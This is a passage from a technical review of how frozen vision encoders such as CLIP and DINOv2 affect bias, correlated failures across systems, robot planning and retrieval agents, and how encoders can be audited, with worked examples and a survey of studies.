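### Bias in VLMs built on frozen CLIP encoders

Ramos and colleagues studied the design most relevant to VLMs, in which a trained projector connects a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen language model. They started with 29 CLIP models that differed in size and training data and, before building anything on them, tested whether each model's bias was the same across different kinds of image.

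One of their measures compares how often a model finds the right caption for images of different groups. They scale the success rates so that they sum to 1, giving shares pₐ, and calculate the distance from equal shares qₐ:

d = Σₐ pₐ ln(pₐ / qₐ)

The measure is 0.020 when success rates are 60% for men and 40% for women, and zero when the rates are equal. Swapping the two rates does not change the value, so the measure captures the size of a disparity but not its direction.

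#### The guitar photographs

For each of 29 models, the researchers grouped 4,614 images of people by the similarity of their vectors. Five groups of at least 100 images were common to all the models: watermarked photographs, sports, music, people walking, and guitars. A model's gender bias over the whole collection predicted its bias on watermarked photographs moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.59. For the other four groups, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.29.

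The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on photographs with guitars. A developer who chose it for a music website because of its overall score might have made the worst choice. Some of the difference between the two rankings is probably noise. In a group of 100 images divided evenly between men and women, the difference in success rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points if the rates are near 50%. But the example still shows that an overall score is weak evidence of a model's bias on a particular kind of image.

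#### The search for transfer

For the second part of the study, Ramos and colleagues chose ten of the 29 models, with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, and built a VLM on each. They trained the projectors on the same data and measured bias in answers to questions and in image captions. Across the various measures and social attributes, they calculated 28 correlations between the encoder's bias and the finished VLM's bias.

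None of the correlations was statistically significant, and most were weak. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between an encoder's bias on ethnicity and the VLM's bias on skin tone. When an encoder performed better on one group, such as lighter-skinned people, the VLM did not reliably give better answers about that group.

This is evidence against a strong and consistent link, but ten models are too few to rule out a moderate one. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95% interval of −0.03 to 0.90 for the correlation of 0.61. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about 30% of the time. The 0.61 is not good evidence of transfer either, because it is the largest of 28 correlations, and the largest would probably be high even if all of them were due to chance.

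A correlation also captures only differences between encoders. If all ten had the same bias and passed it on fully, the correlations could still be zero. The study is therefore weaker evidence that VLMs inherit no bias than that developers cannot easily choose a less biased VLM by ranking encoders.

#### Whether the representations converge

Ramos and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to convergence. Each projector has to produce vectors that the same frozen language model can use, so training makes the projected vectors of different encoders more alike. To test this, they listed the cosine similarities between all pairs of images within each model, then calculated the cosine similarity between the lists of different models. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 before the projector to 0.994 after it.

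That figure is less convincing than it looks. Suppose one model gives three pairs of images similarities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.90, and another gives the same pairs 0.85, 0.95 and 0.90. The models disagree about which pair is most alike and which is least, yet the cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.996. Subtracting each list's average first would change the result to −1, revealing the disagreement. If the projectors made all images look more alike to the language model, the reported similarity could rise without real convergence.

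Complete convergence is also unlikely, because LLaVA-1.5 gave better answers with the CLIP retrained by Li, Zhao and colleagues. This shows that different encoders can still lead to different systems. Partial convergence remains plausible and could weaken the link between an encoder's bias and the VLM's bias. But many developers also train the language model, which removes the fixed target the explanation depends on.

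### When inheritance is likely

The risk is probably greatest when a product uses the encoder's vectors directly. A search tool that ranks images by cosine similarity has no later training that could reduce the influence of a companion feature. Ramos and colleagues cite Ghate and colleagues, who found that CLIP's biases affect such uses.

New components trained on frozen vectors are most likely to inherit a distorted concept when the new data are scarce or repeat the encoder's bias, or when the companion feature is easier to detect than the concept. Data that omit the companion feature are also risky, as the photographs without people showed. A large dataset is not enough by itself, because hundreds of thousands of general captioned images may include very few that show a disease without a hospital's mark, or the mark without the disease.

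The developer can also give exceptions more weight. In the collection of 1,000 X-rays, counting each of the 50 exceptions 19 times would make the mark equally common with and without the disease. But the weighted collection would be only about as informative as 190 equally weighted images, because so much would depend on those 50. If the mark had appeared in every image with the disease and in no others, reweighting could not have separated the mark from the disease, and the developer would have needed new X-rays or an encoder that did not record the mark.

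## Failures shared by systems built on the same encoder

The argument for auditing encoders assumes that many systems reuse the same encoder and so share its faults. But systems that share a fault don't necessarily fail on the same cases, and systems can fail on the same cases without having any component in common. Whether two systems fail on the same cases matters to anyone who buys one to check the other or to take over from it.

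### Common faults and correlated failures

Suppose an encoder gives identical vectors to photographs of a van with its door open and with its door closed. Two companies use this encoder to build systems that report whether the door is open. One system always answers "closed", and the other always answers "open". Both have the same fault, since neither can distinguish an open door from a closed one, but they are never wrong about the same photograph. If the second system also answered "closed", both would miss every open door.

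The correlation r between two systems' failures determines how often they fail together. If each fails on a proportion p of cases, then:

P(both fail) = p² + r · p(1 − p)

If two systems each fail on 10% of cases, and r is the correlation between their failures, then both fail on 1% of cases when r = 0, 4.6% when r = 0.4, and 10% when r = 1.

Systems with different encoders can also struggle with the same cases. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, six VLMs answered questions before and after the relevant part of each image was blurred. The LLaVA models used CLIP, Idefics3 used SigLIP, and the Qwen models used their own encoders. When the examples were ranked by how much each model's output changed, the average rank correlation was 0.51 between models of the same family and 0.37 between models of different families. Most of the agreement therefore did not require a shared encoder. However,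 these correlations compare how much the models rely on the image, not whether their answers are wrong.

### The monoculture argument

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a uniform crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

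In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the second name on the same list. With an independent ranking of equal accuracy, it would gain on average:

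E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the values of the candidates the second firm ranks first and second, and σ₁ is the other firm's first choice. The last term is 1 if the firms disagree about the best candidate and 0 if they agree. If they disagree 40% of the time, and in those cases the second firm's first choice is worth 5 points more than its second on average, independence is worth 2 points.

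The proof's two main premises are that an independent ranking brings a gain of this kind and that the second firm does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, there is an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that each firm does best to use whatever the other does. Yet both firms would be better off if neither used it.

This result depends on competition for the same candidates, so it does not apply to most products built on encoders. Two factory inspection systems, for example, do not compete for photographs. Even in hiring, the harm may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

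Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, made an argument that applies more directly to encoders. They extended the idea of monoculture to systems that share only a component, such as training data or a pretrained model. If the component's weaknesses pass into every system, the same people will get bad results from all of them. Someone whom every employer's software wrongly rejects is much worse off than someone whom one employer's software rejects. To measure this, they divided the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent:

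H = P(all systems fail) / [P(system 1 fails) × P(system 2 fails) × …]

In the example above, a correlation of 0.4 gives H = 4.6.

Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data usually shared more failures, as measured by H, than systems trained on separate samples. Sharing a pretrained model gave less consistent results. The researchers built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, using a frozen CLIP encoder, a fine-tuned CLIP encoder, or the same architecture trained from scratch. Contrary to their prediction, the classifiers trained from scratch had the most failures in common. They suggest that these classifiers picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training prevented this in the others.

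Freezing CLIP produced more shared failures than fine-tuning it, and the same was true of the text encoder RoBERTa. But the experiment did not compare classifiers built on different pretrained encoders, so it cannot show how much a developer would gain by choosing a different encoder from everyone else.

### Cases that are hard for every system

One objection to the monoculture argument is that systems may fail together because some cases are difficult. In the 1980s, software engineers had separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail independently. The versions did not fail independently, and *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts how later theory traced the shared failures to inputs that were hard for everyone.

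Differences in image difficulty alone can produce a large correlation between two systems' failures. Suppose 90% of images are easy and 10% are hard, and two unrelated systems each fail on 2% of the easy images and 82% of the hard ones. Each system fails on 10% of images overall, and both fail on 6.8%. The correlation is 0.64, although one system's failure on a hard image doesn't make the other any more likely to fail on it.

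Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed earlier evidence of monoculture in language models with a method from educational testing. It estimates the probability that model j answers question i correctly as:

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Allowing questions to differ in difficulty removed much of the apparent monoculture and reversed the sign of some correlations.

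Their second experiment showed that a test can also hide correlated errors. When they estimated question difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models' errors seemed almost independent, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. The correlations reappeared as the researchers added models from other developers. A fair test therefore needs a measure of difficulty that comes from outside the group of systems being tested.

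Human performance is one such measure. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) sorted medical images by whether two dermatologists had judged them correctly, and found that human error only partly predicted which images the systems failed on.

### An audit of shared failures in medical images

The most direct evidence about frozen encoders comes from CoFailMed, an audit by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Different Models, Shared Failures*. They tested 11 public encoders, including versions of DINOv2 and CLIP, on segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to a structure such as a tumour. For each of five tasks, they trained four readouts on every frozen encoder, simple components that turn the encoder's vectors into the marked area. Each readout started from different random weights.

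They scored every result with the Dice coefficient, where A is the marked area and B the correct one:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If both areas contain 100 pixels and overlap in 80, the score is 0.8. Choi and colleagues then measured how strongly the scores of each pair of systems were correlated across cases.

| Task | Pairs sharing a checkpoint or release | All other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 0.940 | 0.675 |
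| Left ventricle of the heart | 0.955 | 0.638 |
| Brain tumours | 0.927 | 0.587 |
| Optic cup, in photographs of the eye | 0.867 | 0.310 |
| Optic disc, in the same photographs | 0.870 | 0.230 |

A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. About 80% of the pairs in the first column used the same encoder, and the rest paired two sizes of DINOv2 from the same release. The systems in the first column also tended to make mistakes in the same parts of an image.

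In a larger set of 17 encoders, the correlation also tended to be higher when the encoders were more closely related. It averaged 0.96 to 0.99 for the same encoder, 0.40 to 0.75 for different encoders of one family, and 0.19 to 0.65 for encoders from different families.

These figures probably overstate the similarity of two real products with the same encoder. The paired readouts had the same design and training images, and differed only in their random starting point. When Choi and colleagues used a more capable readout that combined features from several layers, the correlation on the optic cup fell from 0.867 to 0.806 for pairs that shared an encoder and rose from 0.310 to 0.637 for pairs that did not. Separate companies would also use different training images, which the study did not test.

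#### Controls for difficulty and architecture

To control for difficulty, Choi and colleagues divided the encoders' eight families into two groups of four, in all 70 possible ways. They measured each image's difficulty by one group's average score on it, then removed the part of the other group's scores that this average predicted. The gap in correlation between pairs that share an encoder and pairs that don't grew on every task, rising from 0.27 to 0.68 on polyps. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the polyp average for non-sharing pairs must have fallen to 0.32 or lower. Difficulty therefore explains much of the correlation between different encoders, but not the extra correlation that comes with sharing one.

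Sharing an architecture explains less of the similarity between systems than sharing an encoder. Five of the encoders had the same general design but different pretraining. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.77 on polyps and 0.24 on the optic disc, compared with at least 0.96 for readouts on the same encoder. Similar design may still contribute, because networks trained from scratch also had more in common with others of the same architecture. The study cannot fully separate the effects of architecture, pretraining data and image processing.

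### How many independent systems a group is worth

A group of systems that tend to fail together provides less protection than its number suggests. Suppose M systems fail equally often, so that each failure indicator (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) has variance v, and the mean correlation between pairs is r. The variance of their average is v[1 + (M − 1)r] / M. For n independent systems it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective pool size:

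n = M / [1 + (M − 1)r]

Four systems with a correlation of r = 0.4 count as 4/2.2, or about 1.8, independent systems. Adding more systems with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/r, which is 2.5 here.

Choi and colleagues calculated this for groups of four systems with four different encoders, counting roughly the worst third of all scores as failures. The last two columns of the table show estimates of how often a backup would fail on an image where the first system had failed. These estimates are based on their failure correlations and assume that each system fails on a third of images.

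| Task | Failure correlation, different encoders | Effective size of four systems | Backup also fails, different encoder | Backup also fails, shared checkpoint or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 0.53 | 1.56 | 68% | 88% |
| Left ventricle | 0.48 | 1.65 | 65% | 92% |
| Brain tumours | 0.40 | 1.83 | 60% | 88% |
| Optic cup | 0.22 | 2.42 | 48% | 84% |
| Optic disc | 0.12 | 2.92 | 42% | 80% |

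The result for the optic disc covers only 57% of the possible groups, because the others included a system with too few failures to measure.

Fine-tuning the encoders did not reliably make the systems more independent. On the optic cup, it raised the correlation between scores from different encoders from 0.310 to as much as 0.657, and reduced the effective size of four systems from 2.42 to between 1.65 and 1.75. On polyps, the effective size hardly changed. But fine-tuning also improved the scores, so the Dice score below which a result counted as a "failure" on the optic cup rose from 0.52 to between 0.76 and 0.78. The fine-tuned systems had more of their worst results in common, but a developer might reasonably prefer them because those results were generally better than before.

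### Backups and second opinions

A backup helps only when the first system fails, something detects the failure, and the backup succeeds. Based on the table, a backup with a different encoder seems much better for the optic disc and modestly better for polyps.

The benefit of using different encoders also depends on the quality required. Choi and colleagues measured how often the average Dice score of four systems reached a required score in cases where at least one system fell below it. For polyps, with a required score of 0.70, the average reached it in 28% of these cases with four different encoders and 8% with one shared encoder. With a required score of 0.90, both figures were between 2% and 3%.

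Checking one system's answer against another's fails when both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two systems each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 98.8% of the time. This falls to 94.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and to 91.5% if the correlation is 0.8, which is barely better than using one system alone.

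*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar problem when nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

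A majority vote among models can discard a correct answer. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on questions about photographs and estimated that they were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions, the most accurate model was right and the majority was wrong. Giving each family one vote corrected about a quarter of these errors, but it also got some questions wrong that the original vote had got right.

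### When a different encoder adds diversity

Different product names are weak evidence that models are independent. Choi and colleagues tested three models for marking abdominal organs, two from MRSegmentator and one from TotalSegmentator. On CT scans, the three were equivalent to only 1.07 independent models. MRSegmentator was trained partly on labels made with TotalSegmentator's help, and this connection would not appear in a list of encoders.

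Differences in training data and objective seem to reduce shared errors most. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk compared 82 image classifiers in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021). Errors overlapped most between copies of one model trained from different random weights, followed by models with different architectures, then different training objectives, then different training datasets. Combining a standard classifier (76.5% accurate) with one trained on image-text pairs (75.5%) gave 83.4% accuracy. In a similar comparison, a version of CLIP did better on man-made objects and the standard classifier did better on nature, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

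Studies disagree about how much more often models from the same family make the same errors. Bugaud found an error correlation of 0.67 between vision-language models from the same family and 0.53 between those from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more overlap in errors between models from the same developer, and between models that are individually accurate. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested models on rough numerical estimates, found no clear difference in shared error between same-family pairs and other pairs. As models improve, their remaining errors may increasingly be on questions that are hard for all of them.

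Specialised encoders do not always add diversity. Choi and colleagues tested RETFound, which its developers trained on photographs of the eye. On the optic disc, its scores had a correlation of only 0.04 with those of the original 11 encoders, compared with 0.23 among those 11. On the optic cup, in the same photographs, the correlation was 0.36, slightly above the group's 0.31. RETFound could therefore be a useful second opinion on the optic disc, but no more useful than another encoder from the group on the optic cup.

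Encoders that produce different vectors may still share failures. *Ensemble learning of pathology foundation models for precision oncology* (2025) reports that five pathology encoders represented tissue very differently and that combining them improved results, with smaller gains beyond four. But most pathology encoders are sensitive to which hospital an image came from, so the same scanner or stain could still mislead several of them.

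A buyer can test for shared failures by running both systems on the same labelled cases and counting how often they fail together. If they usually do, the cause may lie outside the encoders. For example, all 11 encoders in the CoFailMed audit received images reduced to 224 × 224 pixels, so none of them could have recovered a detail lost in the resizing. Using a higher-resolution image, another type of scan or a human reader might then reduce shared failures more than adding another encoder would.

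## How an encoder's gaps affect agents that plan and act

An encoder's fault can do more damage in an agent, such as a robot or a program that carries out tasks on a computer, than in a system that answers questions about photographs. An agent takes many steps, and each step changes the situation it faces next, so a mistake can affect later steps, but the agent may also get chances to notice and correct it.

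### Three routes from representation to action

An encoder's gaps affect actions most directly through a robot policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers make by training a vision-language model (VLM) to output movements instead of text. The policy receives the scene as the encoder's vectors, so it can't respond to a difference that those vectors leave out.

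A planner uses the encoder to turn both the current scene and the user's photograph of the goal into vectors. Its world model, a network, predicts how the scene's vectors will change after a given action. The planner then searches for actions whose predicted vectors end close to the goal's vectors. The encoder therefore affects both the information the planner has about the scene and how it measures success.

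In an agent that searches documents, an encoder turns each document and each query into a vector. The search returns only the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's, so the language model never reads the rest. An agent that operates a computer from screenshots can miss information in a similar way. If the encoder barely separates an active button from a greyed-out one, the agent may keep clicking a button that does nothing. The retrieval experiments described below use documents, so they don't show how common this is on screens.

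### A cup that is upright or tipped

Suppose a planner has to move a cup to a marked spot and keep it upright. A common measure of success is the squared distance between the predicted final vector ẑ and the goal vector g:

C = ‖ẑ − g‖²

A very simple encoder might produce vectors with two entries. The first is the cup's position in centimetres. The second is 0 if the cup is upright and w if it has tipped over. A slow plan would leave the cup upright but 2 cm short of the spot, and a fast plan would put it exactly on the spot but tip it over.

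| Value of w | Cost of the slow plan | Cost of the fast plan | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | Fast |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Fast |
| 5 | 4 | 25 | Slow |

When w is 0, the concept is strictly missing, and tipping the cup looks like complete success. A probe could perfectly distinguish upright cups from tipped ones when w is 1, but the planner would still tip the cup because tilt adds too little to the distance.

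*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) describes this second problem in general terms and shows that a direction contributes, on average, twice its variance to the squared distance between two random vectors. If half of all cups are tipped and w is 1, tilt has a variance of 1/4 and contributes 1/2. If positions vary with a standard deviation of 10 cm, position contributes 200. Tilt then accounts for about 0.25% of the squared distance, no matter how easily a probe can read it.

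Distances between a general-purpose encoder's embeddings mostly reflect how things look, while a planner needs them to reflect what the robot can do next. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that two states can look similar but allow very different actions.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent misperceives something important on 2% of its steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is:

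1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.364 = 0.636, or about 64%

A frozen encoder always produces the same vectors for the same image, so its errors on an unchanged scene are not independent. If the agent faces one scene for all 50 steps, the chance of any error is only 2%, but an error affects every step. With five scenes of ten steps each, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The average number of wrong steps is one in both cases, as it would be if errors were independent at each step.

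Repeated errors also make retrying less useful. If errors were independent, a 2% chance of misperceiving the scene would fall to 0.04% for two attempts in a row. If the second attempt uses the same image, the chance stays at 2%. A policy with some randomness may choose a different movement and succeed by luck, without any new information about the scene.

Real robots fall between these extremes, because lighting changes and the arm's own movements alter the image. The experiments below measure how often agents succeed, not how often they repeat a misperception, so they can't show where in that range real robots fall.

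### Robot policies with frozen and updated encoders

Researchers have often tested whether a policy works better when its encoder keeps learning. *OpenVLA* (2024), which describes an open VLA with 7 billion weights, reports such a test on a physical robot. Its developers built policies from two VLMs and trained each both with the encoder frozen and with it updated. On tasks such as putting an eggplant into a pot, the frozen versions succeeded in 28 of 60 attempts (47%) and the updated versions in 48 (80%). Almost half of the gain came from one policy on one task, putting corn on a plate, where successes rose from zero to nine out of ten. But the developers abandoned some tests of frozen encoders because the robot was doing so badly, so the figures may understate the gap.

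*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison in simulation, using SimplerEnv, which tests tasks such as picking up a carrot, and Calvin, which counts how many of five tasks a policy completes in a row.

| VLM used for the policy | SimplerEnv, updated | SimplerEnv, frozen | Calvin, updated | Calvin, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 48.0% | 24.0% | 3.86 | 2.86 |
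| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.8% | 25.5% | 4.06 | 2.82 |
| PaliGemma | 55.3% | 13.3% | 3.51 | 0.50 |

Having too few trainable weights does not explain the loss. The 7B model with a frozen encoder still had twice as many trainable weights as the fully trained 3B model, but it did much worse.

To test whether the simulated images had simply looked unfamiliar to the encoders, Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL 4B to predict robot movements from real photographs, then froze its encoder and trained the policy as usual. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7%. When they trained only the language model in the first stage, success was 28.0%. When they skipped the first stage and updated the encoder during policy training, success was 56.3%.

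This suggests that the original vectors lacked details the robot needed, or held them in a form the policy could not learn to use. It also shows that freezing an encoder hurts performance less if developers first train it on suitable data. However, the extra encoder training and the policy training used the same collection of robot recordings, so the improved encoder might not help a different robot as much.

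#### Evidence in favour of freezing

In other experiments, *MAPS* (2025) reports that freezing the vision encoder generally improved the performance of OpenVLA-type policies. In unfamiliar conditions, freezing the encoder's DINOv2 part gave results about 5% better than freezing its SigLIP part.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that training on robot data can erase general features as well as add useful ones. In *HyperVLA* (2025), a policy did better when its DINOv2 encoder was trained at a low learning rate than when it was frozen, but did poorly when that rate was ten times higher. A developer who compares a frozen encoder with a badly tuned one may wrongly conclude that the frozen encoder has everything the robot needs.

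Another option is a policy with no separate encoder, such as the one in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026). It outperformed policies with encoders in controlled comparisons, and updating those encoders reduced its advantage but did not eliminate it.

These studies show that the encoder and its training affect a robot's success, but they don't trace particular failures to missing concepts. To do that, researchers would have to find differences that an encoder doesn't record and check whether the robot fails when those differences matter.

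### Planners that search in a frozen feature space

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a planner on a frozen DINOv2 encoder. They trained a world model on recorded movements to predict the next patch tokens from recent tokens and actions. The planner tries many random action sequences, keeps those whose predicted final tokens are closest to the goal's, samples new sequences near them, and repeats.

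Zhou and colleagues also changed the encoder and measured success on 50 pairs of starting positions and goals per task. R3M is an encoder designed for robotics, and ResNet-18 is a small network trained on ImageNet.

| Encoder output | Maze | Passing through a door in a wall | Moving a robot arm | Pushing a block (Push-T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patch tokens | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DINO summary token | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
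| R3M, single vector | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, single vector | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |

This is good evidence that the representation affects how well a planner performs, and more so on some tasks than others. All the encoders were adequate for the maze, so a gap that causes failure on one task may be harmless in another. The large differences probably come from spatial detail lost in pooling. But the experiment can't rule out that some vectors are harder for the world model to predict, or that distances between them are a poor measure of progress.

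*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested a similar planner on physical robot arms in two laboratories. Its developers froze a video encoder and trained the world model on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The arm always reached a target position, but it grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. The paper attributes the difference partly to imprecise movements. The arm had to place one finger inside the cup's rim, and it had to open the gripper wide enough for the box. The tests did not compare encoders, so they don't show how many failed grasps the encoder caused.

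#### When distance is a poor guide

Even an encoder that records the right information can mislead a planner. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compared distances between a world model's vectors with true distances in a simulated arena. The correlation was 0.67 for positions less than 20 units apart, but below 0.13 in every distance band beyond 40 units. Positions 150 to 300 units apart had slightly closer vectors on average than positions 80 to 100 units apart, so a planner could treat a move away from its goal as progress.

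Walls cause a related problem. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) found that the distance could favour a position that looked similar to the goal but lay on the other side of a wall. Both encoders tested had this fault, and its severity varied by goal.

Frozen features can do better than features learned with a world model. Hu and colleagues measured how well distances between vectors matched differences in task state, such as an object's position and orientation. On Push-T, the rank correlation was 0.70 for DINO-WM's frozen features and 0.13 for LeWorldModel, whose encoder learns together with its world model. Yet probes could recover most of the task state accurately from both.

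Hu and colleagues then trained LeWorldModel's encoder to make the distances match. With one search method, this raised average success by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points on five tasks. Training the encoder only to make the state easier to read gave less consistent gains. An auditor checking an encoder for a planner should therefore measure distances as well as probe accuracy.

### Separating perception errors from planning errors

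To find out how much perception contributes to a planner's failures, researchers can give the planner perfect information. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) did this on 16 simulated robot tasks in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*. They replaced the world model with the simulator and scored each plan by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their targets, so neither the encoder nor the predictions could cause a failure.

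With perfect perception and prediction, a planner that planned five steps ahead succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% of the time when it was 20 steps away. With a learned world model built on a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, the success rate at 20 steps was 40%. Perfect perception and prediction made almost no difference at that distance because the planner could not plan far enough ahead. A robot may have to move its hand away from an object's target position before it can grasp the object, and the planner rates a short plan that does this below one that achieves nothing.

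With targets five steps away, the learned model scored 76%. The difference from 92% suggests that the encoder and the world model together lowered the score by about 16 points, but the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from each.

Alrasheed and colleagues also compared five frozen encoders, each paired with a world model of the same design. The encoders could reliably rank an expert's actions for targets five to ten steps away, while most of the tasks took much longer. The choice of encoder mattered, but the best one depended on the test. DINOv2 ranked first when the alternatives to the expert's actions were random and fourth when they were closer to the expert's.

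### Documents that a search cannot find

A search tool can fail even when its encoder has recorded every fact in the documents. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied tools that use one vector per document. Suppose some query must be able to retrieve any chosen set of k documents out of n, and each document in the set must score at least 2γ above every other document. The vectors then need at least this many entries:

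d ≥ ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

The proof uses the fact that different sets of documents need query vectors at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of such vectors fit in d dimensions. With a million documents, sets of 100 and γ = 0.1, the vectors need at least 425 dimensions. Sets of 1,000 need at least 3,296, close to the 4,096 in the largest vectors researchers commonly use.

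To test real encoders, Weller and colleagues created LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short descriptions of what people like. Each query has the form "Who likes X?", and two descriptions contain the answer. Leading single-vector encoders struggled to include even 20% of the correct descriptions in their top 100 results.

The size of the vectors can't fully explain this. In a version with only 46 documents, the formula requires vectors with three entries, and vectors optimised directly for the test needed 12. Real encoders with up to 4,096 entries still found fewer than 60% of the correct documents in their top two results. They probably had not learned to arrange the documents suitably. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) supports this explanation, since its fine-tuned single-vector encoders fit their training queries but did much worse on new ones.

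Weller and colleagues also gave all 46 documents to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered all 1,000 queries correctly. Finding a document and understanding it are separate steps, so an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro could still fail if its search tool never returned the right documents. Repeating the same query would return the same results.

Changing the search method can help. An encoder that keeps several vectors per document did much better on LIMIT. Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that some tasks require exponentially larger vectors if each document has only one. BM25, which matches keywords, solved LIMIT almost perfectly, but its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when Weller and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, compared with 39% for one of the encoders. Combining keyword and vector search may be safer than using either alone. None of these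 experiments placed the search tool inside an agent, so they don't show how often a failed search causes the whole task to fail.

### Feedback, new viewpoints and extra sensors

An agent can take a new photograph after each action and plan again, which lets it correct for wrong predictions, such as when a cup slides further than expected. Replanning doesn't help with a difference that the encoder never records. If the encoder doesn't record whether a cup is upright, a new photograph of a tipped cup would still match the goal of an upright one.

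In the experiments by Alrasheed and colleagues, feedback raised success from 23% to 30% when the planner looked five steps ahead, and from 36% to 52% when it looked 30 steps ahead. The first gain was therefore smaller largely because of the short planning distance, and it is not evidence that the encoder was repeating its errors.

Moving the camera may give the encoder a clearer view of the cup's tilt. But the planner in *V-JEPA 2* was sensitive to the camera's position, and its developers tried several positions by hand before settling on one. A new viewpoint could therefore improve perception but make the predicted movements less accurate, unless the world model was trained on such views.

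A sensor that does not use the encoder avoids repeating the encoder's errors. Suppose the camera system misses 2% of tipped cups, and a force sensor in the gripper detects 90% of tipped cups whether or not the camera system misses them. The share that both miss falls to 0.2%.

The experimental evidence on extra sensors is less clear. Zhang and colleagues compared two policies based on Qwen2.5-VL 7B on a set of long tasks. Their own camera-only policy scored 45.0%, while ThinkAct, which also receives the positions of the robot's joints or hand, scored 70.9%. They suggest that the position data may explain the gap, but ThinkAct's developers also used reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the position data.

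Developers can also add a second encoder. *PVI* (2026) describes a way to feed another frozen encoder's vectors directly into the part of a robot policy that generates movements, without retraining the original VLM.

If the encoder records the tilt but the planner gives it too little weight, the developer may not need more cameras. The developer can instead train a better measure of progress or adjust the features. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) reports that, after one such adjustment, distances in simulated mazes accurately reflected the number of steps to the goal. A separate classifier that rejects any plan predicted to tip the cup might also be enough.

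## Methods for auditing a representation, and checks on the audit itself

The fourth premise of the argument is that an audit can find an encoder's faults before anyone reuses it. Auditors have several methods, each of which needs different material and supports a different kind of conclusion. An audit can also fail without any sign, so auditors need ways to check their tests.

### Five methods and their limits

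| Method | Material needed | What a positive result shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for merged pairs | A large unlabelled collection and a second encoder | The encoder gives similar vectors to inputs that differ | That the vectors lack the difference |
| Pairs that differ in one concept | Rendered or edited images | The concept itself changes the vectors | That ordinary photographs give the same result |
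| Attributing similarity | Two inputs and the encoder's weights | Which parts of the inputs produce their similarity | That the encoder ignores features the auditor didn't think of |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many vectors, without labels | Features that the encoder may be using | That a concept with no matching feature is missing |
| Probing | Labelled examples of a concept | A classifier can read the concept, or a companion of it, from the vectors | That the later components will use it |

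#### Searching for merged pairs

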